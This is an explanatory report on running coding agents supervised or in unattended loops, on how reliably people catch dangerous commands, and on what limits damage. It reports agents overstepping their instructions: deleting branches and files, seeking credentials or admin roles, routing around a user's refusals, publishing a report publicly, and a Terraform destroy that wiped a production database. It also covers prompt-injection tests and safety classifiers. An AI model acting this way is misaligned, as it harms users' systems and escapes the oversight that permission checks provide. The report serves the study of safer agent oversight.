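# Supervised and unattended runs of coding agents, and how to move between them safely

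## What are the two ways of running a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to reach a goal. If a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, looks for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. Earlier coding assistants completed the line or block a programmer was typing, whereas an agent can take on a whole task. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026, about a year after the tools came into practical use.

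A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. As Robbes and colleagues describe it, the harness sends the model the task and checks the reply for requests to use a tool, such as running a command or changing a file. If the tool is sensitive, the harness may pause for the user's permission. It then carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, repeating these steps until the model signals that the task is done.

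A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. A setting controls how many of these prompts the user sees. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can ask before every file edit and shell command, or edit files without asking but ask before most other commands. The user can also choose automatic approval, the default in recent versions of Claude Code. In this mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

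The conversation between harness and model has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, file contents and command output all use space, and a long task can fill the window.

An iteration is one run of the agent on a prompt, from start to finish. In a supervised run, a person watches an iteration and can step in before the next. In an unattended run, a script or command called a loop starts the agent again after each iteration while nobody watches, and the person reviews the results later. Practitioners call supervised use HITL (human-in-the-loop) and unattended use AFK (away from keyboard).

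### Pocock's two scripts

In a post on 4 January 2026, Pocock (2026), a developer who teaches AI coding through the site AI Hero, described a method of repeatedly starting the agent afresh until a stopping condition is met. *Getting Started With Ralph* gives one script for each way of working, and the two differ by a few lines of code. Both scripts use a plan file, which describes what the finished software should do, and a progress file, which starts empty and records what the agent has done.

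The supervised script is a single command that starts Claude Code with file edits accepted automatically and gives it a fixed prompt: read the two files, find the next unfinished task, implement it, commit the change, and record what happened in the progress file. (A commit is a snapshot of the code saved in git, the standard system for tracking a project's history.) A line in capitals limits the agent to one task. Pocock watches the agent work, looks over the commit and runs the script again.

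The unattended script wraps a similar prompt in a loop. In outline:

```
get a maximum N from the operator; refuse to start without one
repeat at most N times:
    start a new agent in a sandbox, always with the same prompt
    print whatever it wrote
    if the output contains the completion signal: stop
```

N is the iteration cap, and the sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The completion signal is a short marker that the agent is prompted to print once it has finished everything in the plan. The script checks for completion only by searching the output for that marker.

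The two prompts are similar, but only the unattended one includes an instruction for the agent to run the tests and type checks (automatic searches for mismatched kinds of data) before it commits. In supervised runs, Pocock is present and does the checking.

Pocock's *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum* breaks an iteration into steps and includes a sample plan item that shows how they fit together. The item, for a chat application, requires the "New Chat" button to open a fresh conversation. It lists the steps for verifying this (click the button, confirm that a new conversation exists, look for the welcome screen) and has a field called `passes`, set to false. The agent reads the plan to find the items still marked false, and the progress file to learn what earlier iterations did. It picks this item, explores the code around the chat window, writes the feature, and runs the tests, the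 type checks and a linter, a program that flags suspect style and likely bugs. It fixes any failures, then sets `passes` to true, adds a few lines to the progress file, commits and exits. Under the unattended script, another agent starts immediately with the same prompt but picks a different task because the files have changed.

### Why each iteration starts from nothing

By design, the new agent has no memory of the last one's work. Pocock holds that a model's output gets worse as its context window fills, an effect he calls "context rot". Huntley, the software engineer who devised the technique, agrees. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, he puts the usable window at about 170,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text) and advises using as little of it as possible. Both men are reporting their experience with particular models, and neither offers measurements.

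The alternative is one long session. When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Restarting avoids this problem, but the agent then uses tokens in every iteration to reread the plan and explore the code again. Huntley still restarts, though he concedes that this is wasteful.

The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Loop Engineering* that the repository keeps information the agent loses, so anything that has to outlast an iteration must be on disk. Pocock has the agent record the tasks it completed, its decisions and the reasons for them, the obstacles it met and the files it changed. The git history adds a record of every edit and a point to roll back to if something breaks.

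The repository preserves only what somebody wrote into it, though. Huntley tells the agent to explain beside each test why the test exists, because a later iteration will not have that reasoning and may have to decide whether to delete the test. He also reports a common failure in which a new agent searches the code, misses an existing function and writes it again. Mistakes in the files persist too. Huntley took a month to notice that his specification for a programming language defined one keyword twice, for conflicting purposes, and by then the loop had wasted a lot of time on it.

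### What changes when the person leaves

The agent picks the next task in both the supervised and unattended scripts. Before these loops, a developer with a large feature to build would split it into phases and write a new prompt for each. Pocock regards no longer having to do this as the technique's main improvement. A developer who is watching can veto the agent's choice, which is useful because, by Pocock's account, an agent without explicit priorities will often take the first item on the list or whatever looks easiest. An absent operator has weaker control, through the plan file. They can add an item or set a finished one back to false even in the middle of a loop, since the next iteration will read the new version.

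Approval changes more. In the supervised script, the agent edits files freely, but Claude Code still asks before running most other commands, and someone is there to answer. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a permission prompt. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) reports running into this with an early packaged version of the loop, which kept failing for obscure reasons unless the user turned permission checks off altogether. An operator who plans to leave has to settle permissions beforehand by writing rules for what the agent may do, turning on automatic approval, or confining the agent to a sandbox and letting it act there.

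However, a developer can watch an agent without approving each of its actions. Claude Code now starts with automatic approval on, so a classifier does the approving, and a developer can watch all afternoon and get hardly any questions. The developer can still see what the agent is doing and interrupt it.

Errors also come to light later in unattended runs. Someone watching can spot a mistake as it happens, or at the latest when reviewing that iteration's commit. Pocock says his unattended loops usually take 30 to 45 minutes and can run for hours, and he built a tool that messages him on WhatsApp when one finishes. By then, several more iterations may have built on a mistake. Huntley tells readers to expect to wake up now and then to code that does not compile. They then have to decide whether to throw away the night's work and restart the loop, or write a new series of prompts that might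 rescue it.

In an interactive Claude Code session, pressing Escape cancels the running command at once. The user can also type a correction, which the agent reads as soon as its current commands finish. Pocock's unattended script runs the agent in a non-interactive mode, where the user can do neither. Unless somebody kills the process, the script stops only when it reaches the cap, receives the completion signal, or hits an error that makes it exit.

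### From a shell loop to a built-in command

Huntley published the technique in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the hapless schoolboy in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is one line of Bash, a command language for Unix-like systems:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds the same prompt file to the agent forever. Unlike Pocock's version, it has no cap and no completion signal. Huntley used the method to build a programming language called CURSED, which Dex reports Huntley launched that September. Huntley thinks the method could replace most outsourced work on brand-new projects and expects it to get such a project about 90% of the way, but says he would never use it on an existing code base.

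The idea spread widely in the last weeks of 2025, and Anthropic released an official plugin, *Ralph Loop*, in December. Its listing shows 196,527 installs. When the agent tries to finish, the plugin stops it and feeds it the prompt again. Dex thought this missed the point, which was to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not to run forever.

Built-in commands came next. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) dates Claude Code's `/loop` to March 2026, goals in Codex to April, and a `/goal` command in Claude Code and other harnesses to May. OpenAI took goals in Codex out of the experimental stage on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026) and advertised the feature as able to keep working "even across hours or days".

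Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt at an interval, for instance to check every five minutes whether a proposed change has drawn comments or failed its tests. It runs on the user's computer and stops when the computer is switched off. The `/goal` command takes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and keeps the agent working until the condition holds. According to Anthropic, each time the agent finishes a turn (one complete response, with any number of commands in it), a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn, using the model's reason as guidance.

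Unlike Huntley's loop, `/goal` stays in one session. The agent keeps its memory of earlier turns, and the context window keeps filling.

The practice got its name in June 2026. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said, "I don't prompt Claude anymore", and explained that his job was to write the loops that do. Five days later, Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, posted similar advice for developers in general, and Osmani called the practice "loop engineering" the same day. Lulla and colleagues have since proposed defining loop engineering as the design of automated structures that call a coding agent repeatedly, on a schedule or in response to events, with a stop condition that a machine can check. They add that a good loop also keeps its state between runs, has something other than the code's author verify the code, limits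 spending, restricts what the agent may change without approval, and specifies when a person should step in.

Many engineers were unimpressed. Lulla and colleagues quote one dismissal, "a renamed cron job" (cron is the old Unix program that runs commands on a timetable). The criticism has some force. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz drew on about 210 replies from practitioners and concluded that most of their concrete examples were timed jobs or reactions to events, now handled by a more capable tool. Some developers also suspected AI companies of promoting the practice because it uses so many tokens. In the discussion of Orosz's article, one commenter replied that the agent itself is what's new, because it does not behave the same way twice and so needs guardrails that an ordinary script doesn't. Another proposed that a scheduled agent becomes a loop only when the outcome of one iteration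 feeds into the next. Pocock's script passes that test because of its progress file, while an agent that summarizes the same inbox every morning would fail.

Lulla and colleagues also looked for autonomous loops in GitHub repositories. They began with 36,710 that a language model had classified as properly engineered software projects, and removing duplicates and dead links left 36,487. Automatic searches in August 2026 flagged 256 of these for inspection. Claude then proposed labels, and one of the researchers checked them against run records. This review confirmed autonomous loops in 217 repositories, or 0.59% of the 36,487.

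Most of these work very differently from Pocock's script. In 180 of the 217, an event in the repository started the agent, usually a new pull request (a proposed change awaiting review), which the agent then commented on. Only 21 ran mainly on a schedule. The method can barely detect unattended runs on a developer's own machine, because `/loop` and local timed jobs leave no trace on GitHub, and a script like Pocock's would leave little beyond ordinary-looking commits. The 0.59% is a minimum for open-source projects and doesn't measure how many developers leave a loop running overnight on a laptop.

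### Degrees between the two

Many ways of working fall between watching every iteration and watching none. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, by Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, presents the Claude Code team's scheme, which sorts loops into four kinds by what the person gives up. Osmani later shared the scheme with his readers, and people often credit him with it.

| Kind of loop | What starts it | What ends it | What the person hands off |
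|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The agent judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt | The goal is met, or the turns run out | The stop condition |
| Time-based | A set interval | The person cancels it, or the work is complete | The trigger |
| Proactive | An event or schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until someone turns it off | The prompt |

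Pocock's supervised script is close to a turn-based loop, and his unattended script is close to a goal-based one, since he starts it by hand and it runs until it completes the plan or reaches the cap. Anthropic's example of a proactive loop goes much further. Every hour, an agent checks a feedback channel for bug reports, and it is not allowed to stop until it has sorted, acted on and answered each one it found. For every bug that needs fixing, other agents explore three solutions in parallel and another agent judges them.

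The scheme classifies runs by who starts and stops the work, not by who approves the agent's actions or whether anyone is watching, and these can vary separately. Anthropic notes that setting a goal does not change the permission setting. Automatic approval removes the prompts before individual actions, while `/goal` removes the need for a new prompt after each turn. A user could approve every command by hand in a goal-based loop, or leave a turn-based run alone for an hour with automatic approval on, and the table would not show which run was supervised.

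The people who popularized the loops also mix supervised and unattended runs. Huntley describes watching the output while his loop built CURSED, looking for bad habits that a change to the prompt might fix. Pocock writes that he has run unattended loops only "a few times" and that most of his use is supervised. Osmani (2026) writes in *Practical Loop Engineering* that he typically runs up to about five agents at once, leaving some alone and watching others closely.

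## How much does a person at the keyboard catch?

Having a person approve each risky step makes a supervised run safer than an unattended one only if that person refuses the bad steps. Anthropic published a test of how often people refuse them in August 2026, when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers.

### 1,053 testers, one bad command each

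Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, supplied by a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

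The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. Automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automatic approval blocked it | Automatic approval allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
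| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that automatic approval let through. At that rate, a person who kept answering prompts as a backup to the classifier would catch about one in twenty of the commands it missed.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

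The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change of default. The testers weren't risking their own code or credentials, which probably made them less careful, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figure can't show whether everyone catches some or a few vigilant people catch most. Anthropic didn't list the commands in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how well they happened to suit the classifier. It also didn't say whether the planted command came at a random moment. If the timing wasn't random, the people who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Automatic approval still missed 11%, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out.

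These problems probably don't explain all of the 75-point gap. But the human figure could be much higher under other conditions, and independent evidence suggests that it is. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action of an agent handling a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They were selective, with 88% letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that the user was travelling.

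Yan's participants had an easier job than a developer. The whole session took about 11 minutes, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. A developer may approve dozens of harmless commands, all in shell syntax, before reaching one that matters. The overreach, such as a $12 insurance policy, was also milder than Anthropic's planted commands, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

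An informal online game offers similar evidence. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports that players let through about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. The players chose to take part and were presumably watching for bad commands, so the game is a poor guide to ordinary work. It does suggest that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one.

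### What developers do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after enough prompts. Most agent commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The more telling comparison is with the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 39% of which users reject.

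Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

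Users miss harmful actions partly because approval prompts are too frequent or contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31 (some reports fall into both groups), the prompt didn't show enough for the user to judge the action. For example, a prompt might show `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal what that code does.

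Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own permission setting, and some may approve by hand because their work is riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to everyday use.

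Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

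Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to take more care when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and about half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that hold secrets, without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, and didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

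### Why attention fades

Two effects from older research probably contribute. One is habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

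Habituation also occurs outside the laboratory. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their mobile devices and saw permission warnings. Participants heeded the warnings much less by the end. When the warnings kept changing in appearance, this decline was slower, and people still heeded most of them after three weeks.

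The other effect is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection over a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched or listened for occasional brief signals, and missed more of them after the first half hour. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

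Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, an observer can start missing signals because sensitivity falls, making signals harder to tell from non-signals, or because the criterion shifts, so that the observer wants stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking altogether for stretches of a watch. Researchers need the false alarms as well as the hits to separate these explanations. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they had stopped noticing dangerous commands, or that they noticed something odd and approved it anyway.

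Bad commands are also harder to catch because they are rare. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a study of people monitoring displays, notes that observers miss rare targets more often than frequent ones, and that the difference grows the longer they watch. A person supervising an agent that nearly always behaves well faces the same conditions.

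Unlike the signals in Mackworth's task, a permission prompt is hard to overlook because the agent stops and waits, but the developer can still miss what it means. The finding that urging people to pay attention doesn't work is still consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives little reason to expect that more warnings about the dangers would make people read the prompts.

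### What a watching person adds besides refusals

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

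People can correct an agent without waiting for a permission prompt. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of their respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. One interviewee had given an agent access to a workspace with several projects and asked it to change one of them, but it changed others too. Its permissions allowed the extra edits, which were wrong only because the developer had asked for something narrower.

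The person at the keyboard often knows things that are nowhere in the repository. In the scalex.dev game, players were most divided over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the user's shell settings, and approved it 45.9% of the time. The command exposes credentials if the developer stores API keys or other secrets in that file, and is otherwise harmless. The developer knows whether the file contains secrets, but the agent can't tell until it reads the file. Instructions have similar gaps, and 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Supplying context takes time, though. One respondent reported spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", which in the worst case takes longer than doing the job by hand.

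Watching also helps when an agent works around a refusal, because the person can at least stop it and check whether its new route is acceptable. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex and denied several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another route. Users often want an agent to do that, but this interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals.

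Following an agent's work as it happens may also help developers maintain their understanding of the code. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers for *Hedwig*, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve worried that agents were eroding their understanding of the codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs slipping through review. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to understand what an agent had done when only the final result was visible.

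Supervising a coding agent doesn't guarantee that a person understands its code. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Supervision is also tiring. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate ten supervision activities, and 63% rated at least five of them very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated that way was understanding code they hadn't written. Even so, 83% said agents had reduced their workload overall.

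### Which kinds of attention work

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people approve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's code while working with it. They gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the code was wrong but passed the checks that the researchers supplied, which participants knew covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

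In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the researchers required. In 23, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested a specific risk that the requirements created, and these tests led to 26 of the 28 fixes. For example, one task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example might not expose that error, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

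Programming skill mattered as well. Beginners fixed about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback may help, as it did for Mackworth's observers. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of that. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that the alertness fades.

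Reviewing plans looks like the best use of the user's attention in a supervised run. A plan comes before the work, covers many actions and is written in ordinary language. The 39% rejection rate shows that users read plans and are willing to reject them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems, since they can reject a plan for reasons of taste. Wu and colleagues' respondents most often interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, and both problems can be visible in the plan before the agent has edited a file.

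Developers already do some of their supervision this early. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. They also found developers treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, an assumption that also misled many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants.

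During a run, people prefer a few pauses to constant questions. Eleven of the 21 engineers in Shukla and colleagues' study wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Looking at the changes also seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings. That is a correlation, and careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to reject risky actions.

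The main reason to have a person review irreversible steps is the harm a mistake could do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. Yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands when these were mixed in with ordinary ones. Intending to check carefully is unlikely to be enough if a deletion prompt looks like the fifty prompts before it. Vance and colleagues' results suggest making such a prompt look different, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that it state whether the action can be undone.

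Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan had another group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each request themselves. The comparison is exploratory, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was running. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, without anyone having to pay attention.

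Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it conceded in its earlier post that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Few people can be that careful for a whole session. They are more likely to manage it if the agent runs routine commands under automatic approval but stops before changing a production database and shows them what will change and how to reverse it.

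## What can go wrong in an unattended run, and what limits the damage?

A clear warning before a change to a production database helps only if somebody is there to read it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and describes six levels of agent autonomy, according to what a person still approves. At level 3, the person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, they review only the outcome, such as a pull request or a deployed app, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same coding agent moves from level 3 to level 4 when its operator starts a loop and leaves.

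### Four causes of harm

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, and in most of the cases it has published, the agent did more than the user had asked. One agent deleted git branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. A fourth hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine's settings for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager". They are hard to recognize because each one would help with the task and is wrong only because the agent didn't have permission.

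Anthropic has also described three actions that automatic approval blocked inside the company, one of which was overeager in this sense. A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

An agent can also misjudge what an action affects. It may treat a shared resource as a private test copy, or somebody else's branch as its own. When one user typed "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to a colleague. Another of the three blocked actions was probably the same kind of mistake, although Anthropic doesn't explain what led to it. During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that a cluster manages together) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running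 on hundreds of GPUs.

In a similar misjudgment outside Anthropic, an agent rebuilding a test environment deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated junctions, which point to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them out of the test environment.

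In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. None of the examples Anthropic has published from its log involves prompt injection, so the evidence comes from tests. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models with automatic approval on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded when Codex used its own automatic reviewer and 19.03% when Codex had full access.

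The Claude models resisted attacks nearly as well with permission checks off, when an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the classifier accounts for little of their resistance. The attacks were also a fixed set developed against an older Claude model, so a low success rate for them doesn't guarantee a low rate for new attacks.

An early mistake can also grow as the agent keeps working. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He works for the hosting company Railway and gives no figures, but the remaining action that Anthropic blocked fits his description. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

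In a loop, a mistake in a file can carry over into later iterations, as happened with Huntley's faulty specification. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment of 320 runs with Claude Code and Codex in which the agents had an outdated instruction file that conflicted with the existing code. Unless another instruction corrected them, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. If one iteration writes something false in the progress file, such as that a task is finished, later iterations will probably take it as true.

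### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep when the request is harmless. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of junk, two project files and `.env.old`, a backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but three of the four agents in the paper's example deleted the credentials too. The test system logs the agent's actions, compares the files before and after, and applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent changed anything, or read anything sensitive, without authorization.

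For part of the study, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one included a block in the prompt stating what the agent was authorized to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% (13 of 76) without it. Without the block, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

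The effect is probably smaller in general use, because the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied other features, such as prompt style and file complexity, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The small test was also unstable, since a repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 gave 6.6% without the block instead of 21.1%. The rules also overcount somewhat. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms, all from one of the 24 kinds of scenario.

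The harness made a larger difference than the wording. Across the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. Claude Code ran without its permission checks, so neither a person nor an automated check supervised the agent. OpenHands finished about as many tasks, not counting runs that timed out. But an unattended run can't simply copy OpenHands' approach, because nobody is there to answer when the agent asks.

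Stating the scope takes a few lines, and a loop that reuses its prompt will repeat them in every iteration, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is closer to 2.6 points than 17. But Sonnet 4.6 still overstepped in three of 76 runs with those lines in the prompt, and a single overstep can destroy a database.

### A database deleted with its owner at the keyboard

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups. Nolan (2026) reported in March, in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that Grigorev had been using Claude Code to update a new website. Grigorev gave his own account in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

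He managed his course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

To save money, Grigorev wanted his new project to share the old one's network. Claude Code advised setting up a separate Terraform project, but he overruled it. He was on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file, Terraform's record of the existing platform, was still on his old laptop. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had turned permission checks off, so the agent was already creating them while he wondered why there were so many, and he had to stop it partway through.

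Grigorev then told the agent to remove only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the old state file across in a zip archive. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it into the folder it was using, so Terraform's state file now described the live platform. When the agent proposed running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting resources one by one, he thought that made sense and let it go ahead.

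The command deleted the production database. The nightly backups disappeared too, because Amazon's cloud service deletes them along with the database. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, and after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, the company took 24 hours to make it available.

Grigorev's presence helped once, when he interrupted the unwanted build. He also saw the final command, but he accepted it because he believed the state file still listed only the new resources. He would probably have approved an ordinary permission prompt for the same reason. He had asked for a list before the earlier deletions, and a similar list for `terraform destroy` would have included the production database.

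Grigorev doesn't blame the agent, but he points out that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command. By delegating the small steps, he lost track of a fact that made the last step dangerous.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

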